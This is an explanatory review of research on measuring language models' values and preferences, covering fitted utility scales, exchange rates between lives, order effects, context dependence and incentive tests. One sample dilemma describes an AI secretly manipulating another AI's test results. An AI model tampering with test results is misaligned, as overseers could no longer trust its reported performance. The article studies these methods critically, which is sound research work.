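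The scale fitted the choices of more capable models better. Prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and for the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. But weak models may also fail because they don't understand the question or tend to answer "A" whatever the question is, so some of the improvement may be in comprehension.

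Two other results suggest that the scores aren't just a product of the fitting. In more capable models, the score of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average score of its possible outcomes. In larger models, the researchers could predict an outcome's score from the model's internal activity as it processed the description, but in the smallest model these predictions were barely better than chance.

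This is good evidence that the larger models represent how desirable an outcome is, but weaker evidence that they have aims of their own, because a model could learn from human writing that people would rather receive $5,000 than a coffee mug. Different models' scores also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

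### Exchange rates between lives

The most controversial results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues treated lives from different countries as different goods and calculated how many lives from one country a model would exchange for one from another. The rates were unequal even for models that answer, when asked directly, that they do not rank lives. In the best-known result, GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

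That figure comes from fitted curves rather than a single answer. The model chooses between options such as saving 600 people of one group or 500 of another from a terminal illness. The researchers then assume that the value of saving people rises with the logarithm of their number:

value of saving N people = level for the country + slope × ln N.

The exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers at which the curves for two countries give the same value.

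An exchange rate means little without the slope, because a shallow slope can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. In an invented example, the slope is 0.2 for both countries and Japan's level is 0.46 higher than America's. Saving one Japanese person then has the same value as saving ten Americans, because 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46. But under Case V, the model would pick one Japanese person over one American only 68 percent of the time. It would also pick ten Americans over one American only 68 percent of the time, so the number of lives would hardly affect its choices. With a slope of 1, the same gap in levels would give an exchange rate of 1.6 instead of 10.

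The wording causes another problem because the question presents each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. News that hundreds of people in a country have recovered from a terminal illness might imply a medical breakthrough or better hospitals there. The model's answer could then reflect these inferences as well as how much it values the people.

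Critics also object that a one-letter answer to a bare question doesn't show what a model would do if it really had to decide whom to treat. In an online discussion of whether GPT-4o-mini would value $30 above a life, the paper's first author questioned a critic's result because his own was different. He also explained that the experiments included sums of money as a measuring stick, to make the estimates more precise.

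The paper's main reply to this kind of objection is an experiment with open-ended questions, such as "Which painting would you save from a fire?" More capable models named their highest-scoring option more often, which suggests that the scores don't depend entirely on the A-or-B format. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so only 36.6 percent of the time. Naming a painting is also just an answer to a hypothetical question, so separate evidence is needed to show whether such scores predict behaviour.

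### Rankings that change with the order of presentation

Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders of presentation. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, the average shows it choosing each outcome 50 percent of the time, as it would if the model were indifferent. Wasson and colleagues keep the results for the two orders separate.

Five models were tested in early 2026 with stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and in another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team (loyalty). The model sees two stories and answers "1" or "2" to say which is morally worse. The stories come in six sets, from the most serious to the mildest, with 21 pairs in each set.

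A language model gives every possible next word or number a probability before it writes anything, so the researchers could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly and didn't need to repeat the questions. They tested five models on six sets, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The table shows how many met each of the three standards of transitive choice.

| Model (12 sets each) | Half the time | Nine in ten | Mixture |
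|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

A single order fitted most of the sets, but usually only weakly. The choices were still far from random, since random majority choices among seven principles hardly ever form an order. Of the 24 sets that failed the half-the-time standard, 15 had only one cycle among the 35 possible groups of three principles.

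All 28 people who judged similar stories met the half-the-time and mixture standards, but their test was easier. It allowed for chance, as tests on people do, and combined answers to different stories. A model failed if its probability of making a choice was 49.9 percent where an order required 50.

The mixture standard is especially hard to meet when a model is nearly certain. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than cheating with 99 percent probability, cheating worse than disloyalty with 99 percent, and cruelty worse than disloyalty with 90 percent. These choices meet the nine-in-ten standard but fail the mixture standard, which would require at least 98 percent for the last pair. One of Llama 4's sets also met the first standard and failed the second, so failing the mixture standard doesn't necessarily mean that a model's choices are chaotic.

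The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Reversing the two stories in every pair changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of them it changed whether the choices formed a ranking at all. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six sets of stories and DeepSeek for one, while the other three models never did. Grok's rankings of the most serious stories were almost mirror images:

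| Presentation | Grok's ranking, from worst violation to least bad |
|---|---|
| Original | Liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Reversed | Loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty |

A preference for one position could produce this pattern. If cruelty always appears before cheating, and both appear before disloyalty, a model that always answers "1" will rank them in that order, with no cycles. Reversing the presentation reverses the ranking. Grok's choices in the reversed presentation were firm enough to meet the nine-in-ten standard, the only time they did so.

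When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the half-the-time and the mixture standard. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Gemini met the mixture standard after averaging, although none of its separate sets had. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artefact, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking of the fourth set of stories in both presentations.

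Averaging the results from both orders can cancel out the effect of position and leave the effect of the stories, which may be small. If a model judges cruelty worse than cheating 95 percent of the time when cruelty comes first and 15 percent when it comes second, the average is 55 percent. This ranks cruelty as worse than cheating, even though position affected the answers far more than content did. A person who asks the model for advice will also present the options in only one order, so position can still affect the answer.

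The study has other limits. The researchers had to turn off the models' reasoning because they needed the probabilities before the models wrote anything, and models that can reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. Some stories were more serious than others, which may have affected the rankings but doesn't affect whether the choices form an order. The researchers also didn't check whether the models connect each story with the intended principle.

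### One order or several?

If one ranking fits a model's choices badly, several might fit better. Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven models that anyone can download. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

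The researchers first looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. To estimate how many would arise by chance, they simulated choices from the single scale that best fitted each model's answers, without assuming a normal or logistic curve. In nearly every case, the model's real choices contained more or larger violations than the simulated ones, and this held when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

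This rules out a single order with independent random variation that is the same for every item, as in Case V or the Bradley–Terry model, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues use, which gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose three outcomes have typical levels of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the description of the first is so vague that its spread is 3, while the others have spreads of 0.1. The second is then chosen over the third almost every time, but the first is chosen over the third only 63 percent of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the outcomes have a single order. However, unequal spreads can't explain a cycle in the majority choices, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

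Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, in which a language model follows one of up to five Bradley–Terry scales each time it answers, and sometimes picks at random. When fitted to four-fifths of the pairs, the mixture in most cases predicted choices on the rest at least as well as a single scale did. It helped most with half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all with cities and jokes.

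A mixture of orders needn't mean that a model has several sets of values. The method found several orders in DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city size. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of them, which together accounted for 41 percent of the choices, and 41st in the most common one. These orders reflect different mistakes about a fact. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and it might also explain some of the moral results. One of Gemma 3 12B's two main orders favored sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers, which is hard to interpret as a moral outlook. A single order was enough to describe the choices of the newer Gemma 4 31B, and it favored sparing both.

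The number of orders is uncertain too. The method found the equivalent of 4.89 equally common orders in DeepSeek-R1's moral choices, close to the maximum of five. In simulations, however, it worked well only when there were four or fewer. For five of the seven models, it also found more than one order in choices between jokes, where allowing for several orders hardly improved the predictions.

At first sight, these results conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 22 percent of their sets fitted a mixture. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

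| | Wasson and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five widely used models, with reasoning off | Seven smaller models, some of which reason before answering |
| Alternatives | Seven moral stories per set | 50 jokes, people, cities or isotopes |
| Data | Probabilities of the first word | Repeated answers |
| Wording and order | One wording, each order tested separately | Four wordings and both orders combined |
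| Test | Does any mixture of orders fit exactly? | Does a mixture predict better than one scale? |

The last difference is probably the most important. Any choice shares that Chawla and colleagues' mixture model can produce also meet Wasson and colleagues' mixture standard. So if an AI system's choices fail that standard, the mixture model can't describe them exactly, but it may still fit them more closely than a single scale does.

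Combining answers across wordings and item orders also favours a mixture of rankings over a single one. If a model follows one ranking when an item comes first and another when it comes second, the combined answers will look like two sets of preferences. Chawla and colleagues showed that a simple single scale fails to fit the answers even within one wording and order, but they fitted the mixtures to the combined data. Some of the rankings they found may therefore appear only when the question is asked in a particular way.

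### Better versions of the same outcome

Another way to test a model's scale is to improve one outcome in small steps. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For a recession, the versions might range from economic collapse to a brief downturn. They used these seven-step ladders in two tests.

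When models compared the steps of a ladder with each other, they picked the better version 97.3 percent of the time on average. Models also compared every step with 30 fixed statements about other topics. As the recession gets milder, a model should choose it over a given statement at least as often as before. But this held at every step in only 59.5 percent of the seven-step series, averaged over 16 versions of models.

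| Model | Better step chosen in direct comparisons (reasoning off) | Share never falls (reasoning off) | Share never falls (reasoning on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 70.7% |

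Reasoning helped five of these six models, and it helped the three GPT-5.4 models most, so results from models with reasoning turned off, such as Wasson and colleagues', may not also hold when it is on. The effect of size was less clear. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that larger models always have more coherent preferences. However, companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

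The gap between the two tests shows that an alternative can have a clear rank among similar alternatives but an unclear one among a wider range. Two versions of a recession differ in only one respect, so the better one is obvious. Comparing a recession with a new law on AI companions is much harder, and making the recession slightly milder may hardly affect the answer, just as an extra $500 may hardly affect Ruth's choice between banking and design. A small influence in the other direction, perhaps from the wording, can easily outweigh the improvement.

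Asking more often wouldn't necessarily remove such pushes. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word every time, so its ten answers with the options in the same order will often be identical. A fall in the share may therefore reflect a repeatable contradiction rather than random error. For example, the model may consistently choose a deep recession over the law, a mild recession over the deep one, and the law over the mild recession.

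A series can also pass trivially. If the fixed statement is so attractive that the model always chooses it over even the mildest recession, the share is zero at every step and so never falls. With reasoning on, 80.1 percent of Opus 4.6's series never fell, but only 58.0 percent showed a statistically reliable rise, so at least 22 percent passed without a reliable rise.

Selecting the ladders probably made the direct comparisons look better, because the researchers kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in the right order. GPT-5.5 also checked whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of the 146 original ladders, nine clearly passed this check, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive but could stay if they passed the remaining checks. Some steps may therefore have changed something else too, in which case a fall in the share could be reasonable.

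The results varied a lot by topic. With reasoning on, 89 percent of the series about life and species never fell, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

The test would be more informative if the researcher looked for the step at which the model's choice switches, like the number of prevented burglaries at which Ruth accepts the cameras. If the choice switches back and forth, or switches at a different step when the presentation order is reversed, the researcher should report the range of steps instead of a single score.

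## Do measured AI values carry over to other contexts and to behaviour?

The scales fitted to language models come mostly from bare questions, in which a model picks between two outcomes or two stories. People usually ask models for other things, such as articles, plans or advice. A ranking from bare questions can predict how a model will handle those requests only if the ranking stays roughly the same in other settings and has some influence on the model's behaviour.

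### The same choice inside a writing task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They named the task before the question and, after it, told the model to reason within that task and then choose A or B. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, the model got only the question. The researchers tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

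In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices in every pair of conditions. Of these 300 comparisons, 37 percent showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers also tested whether smaller changes, to the wording and the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), had the same effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

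| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A test at the usual threshold gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time, so the temperature had no detectable effect and the wording had little. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues' scales were also stable under translation into seven languages, changes in capitalisation and option labels, and the addition of unrelated text before the question. The order of the options matters more. The test on countries used only the decisions that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, about 80 percent of the trials.

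Even the answers to the two factual questions, about democracy and life expectancy, differed significantly in 31 percent of comparisons, versus 40 percent for matters of taste. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South shifted by 1.9 places between tasks. All five models favoured the North more in the neutral condition, which asks the bare question, than on average. Results from that condition therefore can't stand in for an average over the other contexts.

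The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and a nuclear war. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstone scale for each context, with "no change" fixed at zero. The overall rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across the models, 61 percent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. The ranks of outcomes about animals and human lives changed a lot, while those of world events such as nuclear war mostly stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, for two in the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

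Exchange rates, calculated by dividing one outcome's score by another's, changed more across contexts than ranks did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This overstates the typical change, because the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates will differ even if nothing has changed. Comparing two contexts at a time gives a factor of 1.55, which is still enough to make a statement like "this model trades ten of these lives for one of those" meaningless without the context.

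Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wants, and none of this shows that a model has five sets of values. A person may make different choices when writing a video script in a client's voice than when writing a school essay, without changing their mind. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know what the script will contain.

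### Abstract questions and dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers about values in general with their choices in concrete cases. They used 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, drawn from principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

The first ranking came from abstract questions such as "Which is more important to uphold: privacy or care?" Every pair of values appeared in both orders and in five wordings, which made 1,200 questions.

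The second ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each of the two actions with the values that supported it. When a model picked an action, the researchers counted a win for that action's values over the other action's values. They then turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

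An Elo rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. In the usual version, the expected chance that value A beats value B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Suppose truthfulness is 200 points ahead of protection, and a result can move a rating by at most 32 points. Truthfulness is expected to win 76 percent of the time, so a win adds only about 8 points (32 × 0.24), while a loss subtracts about 24 (32 × 0.76).

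The two rankings had little in common, with a rank correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the abstract and first in the dilemmas. The negative signs could easily be due to chance, because two random orders of 16 values have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.32 more than a fifth of the time. But if both methods measured the same priorities well, the correlations should have been strongly positive.

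Chiu and colleagues trust the dilemmas more, partly because those results were more consistent. For Claude, agreement between the rankings from five settings, such as healthcare and education, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the five wordings of the abstract question was 0.55. However, the dilemmas may be consistent partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each of the same 1,040 short questions into stories in several settings, so the same conflicts would recur across settings.

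As with Wasson and colleagues' moral stories, more may also be at stake for some values than for others, which could partly explain privacy's high rating. Human raters checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions, but this doesn't show that the stakes were equal. Rankings also depended on who was affected. Across ten models, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower.

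### What happens when models may stay neutral

Part of the gap between the rankings comes from forcing the models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and sometimes let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers excluded these neutral answers when calculating the rankings.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
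|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher across models (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the models could stay neutral on abstract questions, they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Their remaining answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas better than a full set of forced answers did. This differs from the kidney experiments, in which people who would rather have flipped a coin often leaned towards one patient. Any abstract leaning a model has between "privacy" and "care" seems to be a weak predictor of what it will pick in a particular story.

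That doesn't make the middle row the right protocol. Leaving out neutral answers can distort a ranking, because a value's score then depends on which comparisons are left. If a model's only non-neutral answer about creativity puts it above adaptability, creativity gets a perfect win rate without being compared with privacy. The problem is worse in the last row, where some Mistral models stayed neutral in nearly every dilemma, leaving hardly any choices to build a ranking from.

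Adding or removing "depends" as an answer option can make the same model look inconsistent or fairly consistent, so none of these correlations should be quoted as the size of the gap between models' stated values and their behaviour. A report should give the share of neutral answers next to the correlation, since a model that answers "depends" to everything has not contradicted itself.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring models' choices closer to their stated values by including each model's own ranking in its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely helped and often made the match worse, as it did for all the Claude models. One possible reason is that a ranking of 16 values doesn't settle most dilemmas. For example, a ranking that puts care third and truthfulness fifth doesn't determine whether a small kindness justifies a large lie.

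### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

The dilemmas are still hypothetical, since the model only has to name an action. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work.

The study first measured preferences in the usual way, by having seven models choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and domain.

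The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own scale and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for, and a majority vote decided the winner. If the scale measured something that motivates the model, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

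They didn't, although other changes to the prompt affected quality:

| Comparison | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do excellent work against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome gave a clear advantage in none of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while the appeal gave one in 25. The 8,400 comparisons of preferred and dispreferred outcomes put the average between 48.7 and 53.6 percent, so any effect is small.

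### Was the incentive a fair test?

Several obvious objections fail. Entries for preferred outcomes won no more often when the outcomes were further apart on the scale, so the gap being too small does not explain the result. The models were not already doing their best, because the appeal improved the same kind of work, while a preferred outcome did not. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, so a lack of time to think about what was at stake does not explain the result there. The prospect of saving 1,000 people did no better than a competition with no outcome at all, so it is also not enough to reply that saving lives is a good cause even when it ranks low.

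A more serious difficulty is that an appeal to do excellent work is an instruction, which companies train models to follow, while a promised donation is only an incentive. Incentives matter for people because effort is tiring and they would otherwise hold some of it back. It isn't clear that models hold back effort in this sense. The appeal made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer reports, so the "effort" may partly be a style that the models adopt when asked.

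The models wrote worse entries for harmful causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This is the best evidence that a consequence can affect quality without an instruction. But companies train models to avoid helping with harm, so the drop may be a milder form of refusal. The result also doesn't show that a good outcome could improve the work.

The models may also have had little reason to believe that the sponsor would pay. A person who doubted that anyone would fund the pandas wouldn't write a better essay for them either, but could still sincerely prefer saving pandas to saving mosquitoes. The experiment therefore counts against reading a high score as a desire that drives everything a model does, but it is weaker evidence that the scores have no influence on decisions where the preferred thing is an option.

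Such decisions seem to follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama, Souly and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Chiu and colleagues report that the priorities measured with their dilemmas help predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks that they then had to carry out. All had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This tests behaviour more directly than a promised donation, because the choice determines what the model does next.

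### Estimating preferences and errors together

When behaviour and a questionnaire disagree, the cause may be poor decision-making rather than different preferences. A player who gives little to a shared fund may not care about the others, or may have failed to see that giving would pay off later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate both at once. They assume that a language model values a result according to

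m × [(1 − a) × own winnings + a × partner's winnings] − q × gap between the two + v × effect on the environment.

Here m, v and the size of q add up to 1, and a is the share of the money's weight that goes to the partner. Two further numbers describe how these values turn into choices. One, β, is how closely the choices follow the values, and the other, ε, is how often the language model ignores them and picks at random. For a choice between two options worth u₁ and u₂,

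P(1 over 2) = (1 − ε) × e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₂)) + ε / 2.

If the first option is worth 1 more than the second and β is 2, a language model that never picks at random chooses the first option 88 percent of the time. This falls to 84 percent for a model that picks at random in a tenth of cases.

The researchers fitted the formula to fifteen tests, ten established ones from research on people and five of their own. In most of them, the language model divides money between itself and someone else or trades money against the environment. Separately, the researchers fitted a fuller version of the formula to three games of up to five rounds. This version also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. In one game, two players each get 10 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Each token put in returns less than one token to the giver but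 more than one to the two players together. In another, the players contribute to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a common resource that can run out.

With no instructions about what to value, all three language models weighted their partner's winnings about as much as their own in the tests, but gave them close to zero weight in the games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because even in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan, the models won more for themselves in every game than the weights fitted to their test answers predicted.

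The games may have made selfish play more likely, though. The prompt told the language model exactly what rule its partner followed, such as copying the previous move. Such a partner seems more like a program than a person, so the model may have had less reason to care about its winnings.

Estimates from the games matched one another better than they matched estimates from the tests. The researchers gave the language models 23 sets of priorities to follow and compared the weights estimated in each game and test. Estimates from one game were generally about as close to those from another as the instructed priorities were, and for money and the environment they were closer than the tests' estimates. But there were large exceptions. When told to care only about the environment, the language models gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the game about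 the common resource.

Allowing for errors improved predictions of choices the researchers had held out, so it seems better than treating every choice as a pure expression of preference. It still doesn't fully separate preferences from errors, because the formula has no term for wanting to win or for returning a favour, and those motives would be counted as selfishness, generosity or error. The researchers also used only one description of each game, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that another description could give different weights.

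### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers at AI companies can avoid artificial tasks by studying what their models write for real users. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyses 309,815 conversations, in 20 languages, in which users gave one of three versions of its model Claude a subjective task, such as giving advice. The researchers took the 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had found in Claude's replies and grouped them into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation.

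The researchers used a statistical method to reduce these marks to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (getting a polished result). They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't look warm just because more people came to it for comfort.

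The differences between models were consistent but small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61 percent of the time. Across languages, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Someone who asks in Hindi whether a business plan is any good may therefore judge it differently after reading the reply than if they had asked in Russian.

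The analysis has the advantage that nobody designed the situations as tests, but its four axes explain only about 15 percent of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so they came from a model in the family under study. The researchers checked the labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but they don't rule out that the labelling caused some of the differences between languages. The profiles match the company's descriptions of its models, which is reassuring but isn't independent evidence.

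The marks also record which values appear, but not which one Claude would choose in a conflict. If kindness appears in 60 percent of replies and honesty in 40 percent, Claude may still choose honesty whenever the two conflict. Some of the axes also pair values that aren't opposites. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation. Open conflict with users is also rare, as *Values in the Wild* found strong resistance to the user's values in only 3 percent of conversations, mostly where the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. To rank values from such data, a researcher would have to find conversations in which Claude couldn't serve both values, such as when someone asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem they wrote for a funeral, and record which value it chose.
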